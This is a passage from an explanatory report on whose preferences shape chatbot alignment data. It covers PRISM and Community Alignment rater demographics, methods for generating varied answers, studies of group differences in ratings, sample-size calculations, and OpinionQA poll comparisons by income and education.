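The next test ranked the 21 models using Pairwise Rank Centrality. In this method, a hypothetical community uses one model at a time. In each round, a randomly chosen challenger appears, and the community switches to it with a probability equal to the share of past comparisons that the challenger won. A model's score is the long-run share of rounds the community spends with it. With two models, if A wins 60% of comparisons, the community switches from A to B with 40% probability and from B to A with 60% probability, so it ends up spending 60% of its rounds with A.

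PRISM's model rankings changed depending on which raters were counted. Counting only participants born in Africa raised Mistral 7B by seven places, and counting only those born in Asia lowered Llama 7B by seven. These shifts may be largely noise, though. PRISM also ranked the models using repeated random samples of 100 participants, and the middle of the ranking changed considerably from one sample to the next. Only 118 participants were born in Africa and 60 in Asia, so their rankings would be unstable even if they had the same preferences as everyone else.

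Ratings also depended partly on features that had little to do with values. A numbered list raised an answer's score by about 7 points out of 100, and a refusal to engage lowered it by 9. Together, the style and refusal features the team measured explained only 6% of the variation in scores. Values could explain much of the rest, but this result doesn't show that they do.

In the last test, the most relevant to the choice of raters, the team drew panels of Americans, found the model each panel rated highest, and looked at how other groups of Americans had rated that model. Panels of 100 chose a widely liked model more reliably than panels of 10. Panels of 100 men tended to choose a model that everyone else liked less than the one a mixed panel would have chosen. All-white panels did at least as well as mixed ones for the average American but worse for Americans who weren't white, so a developer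 who checked only the average would have missed the harm.

No model suited everybody. Even the best choice for Americans came first in only 45% of the conversations it appeared in, usually against three other models.

The tests of topics and panels compared people by characteristics such as sex, age and ethnicity, but not by education or employment, although the profiles record both. The test results make it plausible that leaving out less-educated people would affect which model wins, but they don't show that it does.

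### Community Alignment's raters

Meta's Community Alignment dataset is larger than PRISM and much less of it is in English. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* reports 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with 66% in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi. A data-labelling company hired the raters in 2025 and paid them $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. For each message, they picked the best of four answers. They were told to follow their own opinion and ignore what the company might want.

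The median rater in Community Alignment made 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM. At least ten people judged answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see directly how much people disagree about the same answers. PRISM participants wrote their own messages, so this is possible there only when several people happened to ask the same thing.

Meta's target population was people who use generative AI, not all adults. It gave the company target figures for age, sex, education and ethnicity, and ran a second round of recruitment to fill gaps left by the first. Education proved the hardest to match:

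| Country | Raters | Completed post-secondary education or went further | Secondary school at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 703 | 74.1% | 16.6% |
| France | 505 | 77.4% | 6.5% |
| India | 1,192 | 81.7% | 14.9% |
| Italy | 531 | 74.5% | 15.8% |
| United States | 672 | 77.1% | 8.2% |

About 78% of Community Alignment's raters are in the more educated group, while 59% of PRISM participants had a degree. The two surveys used different categories, but adding everyone with a vocational qualification would raise PRISM's figure only to 67%. Community Alignment, the newer and larger dataset, therefore seems to have the narrower range of schooling.

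The Meta team gives two likely reasons. Online workers tend to be well educated, and everyone needed some English, even to rate answers in Hindi. The instructions were in English, and raters had to explain some of their choices in English so that the company's staff could check them. The team also removed more than 350 people who failed quality checks, some of which were based on these explanations. The checks caught people who weren't paying attention, but may also have caught some who found it hard to write in a second language.

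Many raters over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call, and some of their work arrived late or incomplete.

The team then selected a subset of 2,215 raters whose mix of age, sex and ethnicity was within 10 percentage points of the targets in each country. It had also hoped to match education but dropped that goal, and it warns users not to treat the subset as fully representative.

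### When no answer reflects a preference

Before collecting the dataset, the team ran a separate survey with better coverage of education levels. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the same five countries, 15,000 in all, and matched them to the national population by age, sex, education and region. Participants read everything in their country's main language, except in India, where they could choose Hindi or English.

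Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and chose one of four answers. For most requests, the answers differed on one of the two value dimensions from the World Values Survey, which run from traditional to secular-rational and from survival to self-expression. One answer leaned toward each end of that dimension, and a third was balanced. The fourth was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The team scored a choice as 1 if it was secular-rational or self-expressive, 0.5 if it was balanced, and 0 if it was traditional or survival-oriented, then averaged each person's scores on each dimension.

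The scores varied widely within each of the five countries but differed little between them. Requests for travel tips apparently don't reveal national differences the way World Values Survey questions about God or abortion do.

Next, 21 models answered the same requests, and a GPT-4o judge compared each answer with the balanced one. In English, almost all the models' scores fell in the secular-rational, self-expressive quarter of the map. In Hindi, some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers.

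The team took the lowest model score on each dimension as a boundary and found that only 41% of people's scores were at or above both boundaries. That figure probably understates the models' popularity, because it leaves out every case in which someone chose Llama's default answer. Americans chose it 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. Random choice would give 25%. The team excluded these choices because the default usually leaned towards self-expression, so two of the four answers usually favoured self-expression. With the default included, people's scores moved towards self-expression, but a substantial share in each country still leaned towards survival values.

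The results are by country, so they don't show whether people with less money or schooling were more often outside the 41%.

This uniformity affects preference data because raters usually compare answers that developers got by asking a model the same question several times. The Meta team reports that 60–80% of sets of four answers included no traditional answer or no survival-oriented one. Its averages across models are slightly worse, with 85% of sets lacking a traditional answer and 70% lacking a survival-oriented one.

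A rater can't express a preference that none of the answers reflects. In one of the paper's examples, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss." A devout widow might want the chatbot to mention her faith. If all four answers recommend time, friends and a counsellor, she has to pick one, and the dataset records a preference for a secular answer. Recruiting more raters like her or giving their choices more weight would repeat the error.

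Asking the model more times is an inefficient remedy. If each answer has the same independent chance q of being traditional, the chance that at least one of n answers is traditional is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If four answers give 15%, q is about 4%, and reaching 60% would take about 23 answers, more than anyone would want to read. Making the model's word choice more random doesn't reliably help either, because it can change the wording without changing the values.

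### Asking one model for deliberately varied answers

The team's solution is called negatively correlated sampling, which means that including one sort of answer makes another like it less likely. It works in these steps:

1. The developer sends the user's message to a model once, not four times, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values."
2. The model writes the four answers one after another. Because it has the earlier answers in view, it can avoid repeating them.
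3. Software separates the answers at markers that the model inserts, and the rater sees them as four ordinary replies.
4. The rater picks the best, which yields three pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer for training.

For Community Alignment, the team also told the model to make each answer self-contained and not to state whose perspective it took. The first set of answers in each conversation had three varied ones and one default.

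In one test, a user tells GPT-4o, "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" When the model is asked separately four times, every reply begins with "Of course!" and asks what is on the user's mind. When it is asked for diverse values, one reply offers a break, another offers help with the task, a third suggests working for just five minutes, and the fourth says that life isn't all about productivity.

Across the models tested, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, which still left 40% without one. The share with a survival-oriented answer rose from 30% to 53%.

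To find out whether the variety helps training, the team took PRISM's opening messages and had an AI judge act as a rater who always prefers one kind of value. It trained models on the judge's choices, then had the same judge compare their answers with the original model's. A result of 50% means that training achieved nothing. These are the results for Llama 3.3 70B with direct preference optimisation, the method that PLURAL also used:

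| Value the judge preferred | Independent answers from one model | PRISM's own answers from 21 models | Varied answers from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49.8% | 52.9% | 81.6% |
| Survival | 58.1% | 60.0% | 85.2% |
| Secular-rational | 51.0% | 51.9% | 64.0% |
| Self-expression | 59.0% | 61.5% | 87.1% |

Using 21 models instead of one made little difference, because the models resembled one another. The team tried four training methods on two models for each of the four values. Varied answers gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations, the exception being steering the smaller model towards survival values by showing it examples.

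The same judge supplied the preferences and scored the results, so the experiment shows that a model can learn these preferences from varied answers, but not that real people would like the outcome. It also tests only two dimensions of value. The diversity of the answers still depends on the model, so an outlook that is rare in its training text could be missing from all four. An earlier pilot avoided this by letting about 200 people in each country write the answer they wanted, but writing an answer takes far more effort than picking one.

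### Comparing the two datasets

PRISM covers more countries and a wider range of schooling. Community Alignment covers more languages and a wider range of answers:

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Countries of residence | 38 | 5 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Source of the answers | 21 models, independently | One model, mostly asked for diverse values |

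PRISM's slider lets participants rate every answer as terrible, which they couldn't do if they only chose the best of four. Kirk and colleagues point out that uniformly low scores are ambiguous. Someone who never gives more than 20 out of 100 may be a harsh marker, or may belong to a community that none of the models suits. Researchers often rescale scores so that each person has the same average, but that would hide the community's dissatisfaction. PRISM also asked participants what was missing from each conversation, so their written comments may record some preferences that no answer reflected.

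Later researchers have used both datasets. Sana and colleagues used a panel of PRISM raters, which changed whose ratings counted but not the answers they had rated. In Agarwal and colleagues' Indian test, PLURAL did better than Community Alignment, so varied answers evidently don't make a dataset the best source on every country.

*Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) grouped PRISM conversations by the rater's location and age, and examined the numbers a small Llama model computes internally as it processes an answer. Before the developer's post-training, the answers raters had chosen and those they had rejected formed separate clusters. Afterwards, the separation was much weaker or absent. This suggests that training on one standard of a good answer can obscure what a model has learned about other people's preferences, though the model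 might still be able to use that information in another form.

### People who are offline or can't read

Neither dataset reaches people who are offline, can't read or know no English. The English requirement is the easiest of these barriers to remove. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a French government website where the public compares answers from two unnamed models in French, with few obstacles to taking part. Visitors still need an internet connection and must be able to read the answers.

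Speech could reduce how much raters have to read, but existing work addresses only part of the problem. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) collected preferences between spoken answers. Its raters lived in the United States and were mostly white native English speakers, and the paper warns that training on such data could teach systems to undervalue other accents and dialects.

*Towards Model as a Library* (Fendji, 2026) proposes software for African languages that lets people with low literacy fill in forms by voice. A small speech model on the device recognizes a fixed list of words without an internet connection. Fendji designed the software for general data collection, not for rating chatbots. It could probably record which of two answers a rater preferred, but not an explanation in the rater's own words, and someone or something would still have to read the chatbot's answers aloud.

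An interviewer could do that, as many do for the World Values Survey, but the length of the answers would be an obstacle. PRISM's averaged 89 words, even though the team had asked the models for 50 or fewer. Four of them would take more than two minutes to read out, and the listener would have to remember the first while hearing the last. Reading out only two would be easier, but would make it more likely that neither reflected what the listener wanted.

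## Do raters from different groups give different ratings?

Recruiting a wider range of raters, as PRISM and Community Alignment did, takes time and money, and it changes a model only if the new raters judge answers differently from the old ones. Some researchers find clear differences by gender, politics and ethnicity, while others find that knowing a rater's group barely helps predict their ratings. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a gap between groups can be too small to predict an individual's choice but large enough to change which answer raters prefer overall.

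### Ratings from 1,095 Americans and Germans

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people through Prolific, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Each person read five exchanges between a user and a chatbot and marked how strongly they agreed that each answer was toxic, stereotypically biased, emotionally aware, sensitive and helpful. This produced 27,375 ratings, 5,475 for each quality.

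All the exchanges concerned gender. One user asked why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". The team generated the answers with a model that had no safety filtering, and told it to write some as a believer in patriarchy and others as an empathetic person. The study therefore covers a subject on which men and women might well disagree, and its results may not apply to ordinary requests.

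To compare groups, the team merged the five response options into three (disagree, neutral and agree) and fitted a cumulative link mixed model, a kind of regression for ordered answers. In simplified form, it is

log-odds(rating above k) = group effects + person effect + context effect − threshold k

An event with probability p has odds of p / (1 − p). The model has two thresholds, one between disagree and neutral and one between neutral and agree. The group effects cover country, gender, age, politics and ethnicity, so each estimate compares people who are alike on the other four. The person effect accounts for some people rating everything harshly, and the context effect accounts for the instruction that prompted the answer, such as the one about patriarchy.

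The effect for men on toxicity was −0.197. Since e^(−0.197) is 0.821, men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. The paper words this as men rating responses "18% less toxic", which makes the gap sound bigger than it is. If a woman has a 50% chance of agreeing that an answer is toxic, a similar man has a 45% chance. The last column of this table does the same conversion for all the statistically significant effects:

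| Group | Compared with | Quality | Difference in odds | Chance of agreeing if the comparison group's is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510 men | 549 women | Toxic | −18% | 45% |
| 510 men | 549 women | Stereotypically biased | −21% | 44% |
| 208 conservatives | 587 liberals | Emotionally aware | +27% | 56% |
| 208 conservatives | 587 liberals | Sensitive | +28% | 56% |
| 138 Black participants | 748 White participants | Emotionally aware | +44% | 59% |
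| 138 Black participants | 748 White participants | Sensitive | +58% | 61% |
| 94 people aged 51–60 | 485 people aged 18–30 | Helpful | −41% | 37% |

These are 7 of the 70 effects the team estimated. Chance alone would produce three or four significant effects at the usual 5% level, but all seven reach roughly the 1% level, where chance would produce fewer than one. So most of them are probably real. Country had no significant effect on ratings of any quality, and neither politics nor ethnicity had a significant effect on ratings of toxicity. But some groups were too small for a reliable result, such as the 28 Hispanic or Latino participants.

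Neither the model nor the published breakdown of participants includes income or education. The study therefore can't show whether poorer or less-educated people rate chatbots differently, or how much of the difference between Black and White participants is due to class.

### Training models on one group's ratings

The team trained separate versions of seven models on different groups' ratings, using direct preference optimisation. Each comparison used equal numbers of ratings from the two groups. The comparison of Black and White participants used at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness from each group, because the 138 Black participants each rated five exchanges. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, then scored the trained models' answers from 0 to 1 for toxicity and as either 0 or 1 for emotional awareness.

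Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than models trained on Black participants'. Training on ratings of one quality did not significantly affect the gap between groups in the other.

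Conservatives and Black participants rated the original answers as more emotionally aware, but the models trained on their ratings scored lower on that quality. This may be because training changes a model less when raters approve of more answers.

Another possible explanation is that the judge's standard was closer to the other group's. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, tested 23 open models as judges of offensiveness, intimacy and politeness. When the models weren't told whose view to take, every model's ratings were closest to those of college-educated people, and most were closer to White raters' than to Black raters'. The judge here, GPT-4o mini, wasn't one of the 23. If it leans the same way, it would give higher marks to a model that had learned White participants' idea of emotional awareness. Ali and colleagues checked its scores on 50 answers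 against two human experts, who agreed with it about 85% of the time, but the experts may have shared its standard.

The experiment is decent evidence that differences between groups of raters carry over into models trained on their ratings, but it isn't good evidence that one group's ratings produce a better model.

### Keeping disagreement or taking a vote

Each exchange had about three raters, and in 85% of cases they didn't all choose the same one of the five options. The team tried five ways of handling this in the toxicity ratings:

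| Training data | Change in toxicity compared with no training |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average rating, rounded to the nearest option | −0.229 |
| Majority vote, with ties broken at random | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only exchanges on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, about 53% more than the 0.158 reduction from majority voting. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information that voting discards.

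Suppose three people rate whether an answer is toxic, and they choose "strongly disagree", "agree" and "strongly agree". No option has a majority, so the computer picks one at random. A third of the time, the training data records the answer as clearly not toxic, although two of the three people found it toxic. Averaging gives "neutral", which is closer to the majority's view, and keeping every rating preserves all three opinions. With five options and about three raters, such ties must be common, which would explain why voting did barely better than using one person's rating.

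This result is a good reason not to take a majority vote among three people on a five-point scale. It is weaker evidence that preserving minority opinions makes models safer, because averaging also removes any record of who disagreed and did almost as well as keeping every rating. The methods also produced different amounts of data. Keeping every rating gave 5,475 judgements, averaging and voting gave one for each of 1,761 exchanges, and requiring full agreement left only about 260. That shortage probably explains much of the last method's poor result.

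Merging the response options also lost information. When the team reduced the five options to two and dropped the neutral ratings, training lowered toxicity by 0.198 instead of 0.242.

Keeping every rating still produces a single model that gives everyone the same answers. The team didn't ask the people who had been in the minority whether they preferred this model.

### Evidence that group membership predicts little

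In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) had three language models label texts for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness, then compared how often each model agreed with individual human raters from different groups. They used four datasets that record raters' gender and education, three of which also record race. The probability of agreement stayed between 0.46 and 0.55 for every group. The small differences also varied in direction, with models agreeing more with White raters about offensiveness and politeness but less with them in one of the toxicity datasets.

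The best predictor by far was how much the human raters disagreed about the text. This is almost mathematically necessary. If ten people split five to five on whether a comment is toxic, any label a model gives will match half of them, but if they split nine to one, it can match nine. The study is good evidence that these models don't consistently side with one group when they label texts, but it doesn't directly measure how far the groups differ.

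*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* compares its 550 raters by group. Across 2,262 scenarios about decisions such as whether to confront a colleague, men chose the more empathetic action 43% of the time and women 41%. Men and women had equal rates on assertiveness and impulsiveness. Age groups differed most on empathy, at 47% for people under 35 and 41% for those aged 45 to 54. Most raters lived in the United States or Britain, and the study gives no results by income or education.

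Attempts to predict individual ratings pose a stronger challenge to recruiting by group. *Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues, 2025) combined five datasets, totalling 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people, and trained three versions of a Llama model to predict how a given person would rate a text. The first received no information about the person, the second received their age, gender, race and education, and the third received an arbitrary ID number that let it learn from their other ratings.

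For people whose other ratings were in the training data, the demographic details helped a little and the identity number helped much more. Adding the details to the number made no real difference. For people with no ratings in the training data, the details were almost useless. The small gain from the details came mainly from people with a unique combination of age, gender, race and education. The model had apparently used the combination to identify individuals, and had learned nothing about how groups such as graduates rate texts.

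Occhipinti and colleagues draw the same conclusion from this study and from *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025), which compares demographic details, a person's example ratings, and a profile of their values inferred from those ratings. They report that past ratings and values both predict a person's judgements better than demographic labels do. Including income among the labels doesn't seem to change this. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites a 2023 analysis of eight datasets in which age, gender, location, household income, politics and education together explained only a limited part of the variation between raters.

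Part of the advantage of past ratings may have little to do with values, since they also show who rates harshly. Past ratings exist only for people who have already taken part, so they can't help a developer work out what people missing from the data think.

### Differences on particular texts

In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) examined four datasets of harmful language with a method that accounts for both strict raters and unusually offensive texts. In a hate speech dataset with 1,385 raters, no rater characteristic, including education and income, made a clear difference by itself. The same was true of an offensiveness dataset with 262 raters, in which earlier researchers had found differences by age, gender, race and education.

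The results may differ because the earlier analysis didn't include an effect for each rater. The 262 people gave 13,036 ratings, or about 50 each. If an analysis treats one person's 50 ratings as the opinions of 50 people, a few strict men can make men in general look strict. Ali and colleagues' model avoids this mistake by including an effect for each rater. But Maurer and colleagues' method is designed to shrink small, uncertain effects towards zero, and with 262 people it could easily miss a gap of five points.

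Some differences depended on the text or on a combination of rater characteristics. Hateful words affected older people's offensiveness ratings more than younger people's. In the hate speech data, older raters gave lower ratings than younger ones among conservatives but higher ratings among liberals. Averaging by age alone would largely hide this difference. Women may also give higher toxicity ratings than men to comments containing slurs about prostitution.

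To test how reliable such patterns are, the team split a toxicity dataset with 4,309 raters into two similar halves and analysed each separately. Only about half of the effects appeared in both. The only characteristic that mattered by itself in both halves was how much importance raters placed on protecting others from harm. This is a value rather than a demographic category, and the researchers measured it with a questionnaire.

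### How a small gap can change the majority

Suppose that 55% of one group and 45% of another group of equal size prefer answer A to answer B. For two equal groups with shares p₁ and p₂, and an average share p̄, the proportion of the variation in individual choices that group membership explains is

(p₁ − p₂)² / (4 × p̄ × (1 − p̄))

Suppose two equally large groups of raters choose between A and B, and A is preferred by 55% of one group and 45% of the other. Group then explains 0.1² / (4 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 1%, of the variation in choices, and someone who knows a rater's group can guess their choice correctly only 55% of the time. Yet two developers who each recruit from a different group will reach opposite conclusions about which option is better. If the shares are 70% and 30%, group explains 16% of the variation, and the remaining 84% is within the groups.

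| Share preferring A in each group | Variation explained by group | Correct guesses from knowing the group | Raters needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5% and 47.5% | 0.25% | 52.5% | about 1,570 |
| 55% and 45% | 1% | 55% | about 390 |
| 60% and 40% | 4% | 60% | about 95 |
| 70% and 30% | 16% | 70% | about 21 |

The gap between men's and women's toxicity ratings is about the size of the one in the first row. The gap can therefore exist, as Ali and colleagues report, even if gender is nearly useless for predicting a person's rating, as Orlikowski and colleagues report.

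A larger difference between groups can also fail to show up in prediction accuracy. If 80% of one group and 65% of the other prefer A, the best guess is A for everyone, whether or not the rater's group is known.

Averages can also hide differences between groups. If women prefer the more assertive action 70% of the time in half of the scenarios and 30% of the time in the rest, and men do the reverse, both groups average 50%. The similar group averages among the 550 raters don't rule out this kind of difference.

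A narrow pool of raters also makes a group characteristic look less important. In the invented example of graduates and non-graduates, education explains 16% of the variation in ratings if the groups are equal in size, but only about 6% if non-graduates are 10% of the raters. A developer with so few non-graduates in the sample could conclude that education hardly matters.

Small gaps matter more because chatbots tend not to pass on the full range of opinion. The study with 550 raters also asked 25 models for a recommendation 20 times per scenario. Even where people were evenly divided, a typical model recommended the same action more than 90% of the time. The study doesn't show what determines which action a model recommends. If it is the majority view among the raters, a split of 55% to 45% could lead to nearly every user receiving the same advice, and that advice would depend on who the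 raters were.

### How many raters it takes to tell

The last column of the table gives the number of raters needed for an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% level. The standard formula for the number in each group is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Halving the gap between two groups roughly quadruples the number of raters needed to detect it. InstructGPT's 40 or so contractors were barely enough to detect a gap of 40 percentage points. PRISM has 43 participants who didn't finish secondary school, so a difference between them and everyone else on a single yes-or-no question could be reliably detected only if it was about 22 percentage points or more.

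These figures assume one rating per person. If each person gives m ratings, and the correlation between one person's ratings is ρ, each person's ratings carry as much information as about m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ratings. Five ratings per person with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 2.8 independent ratings, so a study could detect an average gap of 10 points with about 140 people in each group. On the same assumption, Ali and colleagues' 510 men and 549 women provided as much information as roughly 1,400 men and 1,500 women giving one rating each, about enough to detect a gap of five points.

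To detect a 10-point gap between groups on a single answer, a developer needs about 390 people from each group to rate that answer, and extra ratings of other texts don't help. Ali and colleagues had about three raters per exchange, and the study with 550 raters had ten per scenario. Datasets like these can detect average differences between groups, but they can't show which individual answers the groups disagree on unless the gap is very large.

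### When to recruit by group

Demographic sampling is most useful for estimating what a population prefers overall, because even a modest gap between groups can change the result. It also lets a developer see who is missing, which rating history cannot show. The case for it is especially strong when a text directly concerns one group. For example, Maurer and colleagues suggest that many women from different backgrounds should rate texts containing slurs against women.

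A person's demographic group is a poor guide to their values, and a few members can't reliably represent the group. If 55% of a group prefers A, most members of a random five-person panel will also prefer A only 59% of the time. If 70% prefers A, this rises to 84%. Ali and colleagues found considerable disagreement within every group they compared. On a measure similar to Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement about toxicity ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. Developers who want a range of values would do better to ask raters about their values directly, as well as recording their backgrounds.

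Income and education remain the least tested of the common characteristics. *Who Benefits from Alignment?* (Berber and Oğuztüzün) examined both, but with 5,000 simulated people whose preferences came from a model. Ratings from real people mostly concern toxic or offensive language, and the raters are mostly people who do paid tasks online. By the formula above, class explains about 19% of the variation in whether adults in the 1993 study of Brazil and the United States called an offensive act wrong everywhere. If chatbot ratings on such subjects differed by class to a similar degree, about 20 people from each class would be enough to detect the difference.

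## Models compared with opinion polls, by income and education

Few studies of raters record income, but opinion polls routinely do. Researchers can therefore ask a finished model poll questions and see whether its answers are closer to those of richer or poorer people. Some have also asked models to answer as poorer people would, hoping to make up for data that nobody has collected.

### How OpinionQA scores a model

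Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, set the pattern for these comparisons. Their dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 polls of the American Trends Panel, a standing panel of US adults that the Pew Research Center runs. Pew records each respondent's background, so the team could compare nine models from OpenAI and the Israeli company AI21 Labs with 60 groups of Americans. The comparison works in these steps:

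1. The researchers give the model a question with lettered options, ordered as in the poll.
2. They read off the probability that the model gives to each letter as its next token.
3. They set aside any "refused" option and rescale the other probabilities to add up to 100%.
4. They measure how far the result is from each group's answers.

The measure is the Wasserstein distance. It is the smallest amount of probability that has to move to turn one set of shares into the other, multiplied by the number of steps it moves along the scale. For ordered options, this equals the sum of the gaps between running totals:

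W(P, Q) = |P₁ − Q₁| + |P₂ − Q₂| + … + |Pₙ₋₁ − Qₙ₋₁|

Here Pₖ is the share of answers that fall in the first k of n options. The alignment score for a question is 1 − W / (n − 1), which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 when the two sets of answers are entirely at opposite ends of the scale. The overall score is the average over all the questions.

Take an invented question about how much people trust scientists:

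| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not too much | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer respondents | 20% | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| Richer respondents | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Model | 50% | 30% | 15% | 5% |

The model's running totals are 0.50, 0.80 and 0.95, and those of the poorer respondents are 0.20, 0.50 and 0.80. The gaps add up to 0.30 + 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.75, so the alignment score is 1 − 0.75 / 3, or 0.75. For the richer respondents, the gaps add up to 0.25 and the score is 0.92, so the model is closer to them on this question.

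The Jensen–Shannon measure that Durmus and colleagues used for GlobalOpinionQA ignores the order of the answer options. If everyone in a group trusts scientists "a great deal", it gives the same score to a model that always picks "a fair amount" and one that always picks "not at all". A similarity score based on the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for order, gives the first model 0.67 and the second 0.

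### Which groups the early models matched

These are the scores for the poorest and richest of the five income groups:

| Model | Trained with human feedback | Income under $30,000 | Income of $100,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| j1-grande | No | 0.825 | 0.794 |
| j1-jumbo | No | 0.828 | 0.797 |
| ada | No | 0.833 | 0.807 |
| davinci | No | 0.801 | 0.777 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta | Yes | 0.813 | 0.790 |
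| text-ada-001 | Yes | 0.709 | 0.698 |
| text-davinci-001 | Yes | 0.716 | 0.710 |
| text-davinci-002 | Yes | 0.758 | 0.764 |
| text-davinci-003 | Yes | 0.692 | 0.708 |

The four base models, which had only learned to predict internet text, were closest to the poorest group. They also tended to match people with less education, political moderates, Protestants and Roman Catholics. Santurkar and colleagues report that OpenAI's feedback-trained models were instead closest to liberal, well-educated people with high incomes who had no religion or belonged to one other than Buddhism, Islam or Hinduism.

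For income, that description fits only the two newest models. Two older OpenAI models and AI21's feedback-trained model still matched the poorest group best. The gaps are also small. On a four-option question, text-davinci-003's gap of 0.016 equals moving about 5% of the answers by one step.

The larger change was that feedback-trained models matched everyone less well. The score fell from 0.801 for davinci to 0.692 for text-davinci-003 among the poorest group, and from 0.777 to 0.708 among the richest. One reason is that text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. For example, its answers implied 99% approval of Joe Biden, which was higher than his approval even among Democrats. On contentious topics, the model's answers roughly matched the most common answer among liberals and moderates and left out other views.

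None of the nine models closely matched the views of people aged 65 or over, widowed people or frequent churchgoers. Most models' answers were about as far from the American public's as Democrats' are from Republicans' on climate change.

All these models are now obsolete. The newer ones that Occhipinti and colleagues tested as judges leaned towards college-educated raters even in their base versions, so further training didn't create that lean. Training models to follow instructions appears to have narrowed the gap between White and Black raters, which averaged 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for instruction-trained versions on a score like OpinionQA's. The base models in OpinionQA had leaned towards less-educated people, but the two results don't contradict each other, because judging whether an email is polite is a different task from answering a poll about guns.

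### What a high score can hide

A model can appear to side with a group even if it favors no answer. If a model gives 25% to each option in the invented question, it scores 0.97 for the poorer respondents and 0.83 for the richer ones, only because the poorer respondents are more evenly divided.

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo) tested 39 models and found that the order and labels of the options largely determined their answers. After correction for this, the models tended to give every option about the same probability. A model therefore matched a group more closely when the group's answers were more evenly spread, regardless of the model's training data. If poorer Americans are more divided on Pew's questions, that could explain why the base models seemed to share their views.

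Santurkar and colleagues repeated their analysis with different wordings and with the options in a different order, and their results held. That helps with the first problem but not the second. Occhipinti and colleagues guarded against the second by also checking whether a model's most likely answer matched the group's most common one, which doesn't depend on how spread out the answers are, so their finding about college-educated raters is harder to dismiss.

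The multiple-choice format is artificial too. Developers often train chatbots to avoid taking sides on contentious issues, but the models in OpinionQA chose the "refused" option as rarely as 1–2% of the time. A chatbot that picks "strongly favour" when it must choose a letter might present both sides when a user asks the same question in conversation. Santurkar and colleagues leave open whether the leanings they measured appear in ordinary use.

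A low score for people without degrees is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't by itself show that the model is wrong, because it isn't clear that a model should match public opinion. A model that matched a group perfectly would reproduce its prejudices, and no single set of answers can match both Democrats and Republicans on abortion. Someone who asks a chatbot whether a vaccine is safe needs the medical evidence rather than an answer drawn at random from the public. Santurkar and colleagues call OpinionQA a probe and warn developers not to optimise for it.

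### Finding the stage that caused a skew

The groups whose opinions OpenAI's feedback-trained models matched resemble the InstructGPT contractors, who were mostly young graduates. Santurkar and colleagues don't conclude that the contractors' opinions shaped the models, because OpenAI hasn't published the data behind the models it sold or said who the raters were.

A poll comparison tests only the finished model, and several causes could produce the same score. The raters might have preferred liberal answers, or OpenAI's instructions might have led them to. The example answers might already have leaned liberal before raters compared any answers, or a web filter might have removed pages by less-educated writers.

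Testing a model before and after a training stage narrows this down if nothing else changed. Nobody can be sure of that in OpinionQA, because OpenAI and AI21 disclosed too little about their models. Occhipinti and colleagues had a much better basis for comparison, with 11 matched pairs of base and instruction-trained models. But even a matched pair shows only the combined effect of the example answers, the raters and the instructions the raters followed. To isolate the raters' effect, a developer has to train the same model twice and change only whose ratings it uses, as Ali and colleagues did with ratings from men and women.

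### Asking a model to answer as someone else

If a model leans towards graduates by default, a developer can tell it to answer as somebody without a degree, which is called persona prompting. Santurkar and colleagues tried three versions. They gave the group as the answer to an earlier survey question, included a short biographical statement, or told the model to pretend to be, for instance, a Democrat.

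They tested 22 groups on 500 contentious questions and, for each question, used the result from whichever version of the prompt worked best. This is generous, since a developer wouldn't know in advance which version to use. All but one of the models generally moved closer to the groups named in the prompts. But all the groups' scores tended to rise by a similar amount, so the models still represented some groups better than others.

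Researchers have since used personas to produce whole simulated surveys, or "silicon samples". *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) traces the idea to Argyle and colleagues, who showed that a model given the backgrounds of real Americans could reproduce patterns in election surveys. Companies already use such samples to test products. In 57 surveys about personal-care products, simulated customers' rankings matched real customers' rankings almost as closely as real customers' own rankings matched each other when they were asked twice.

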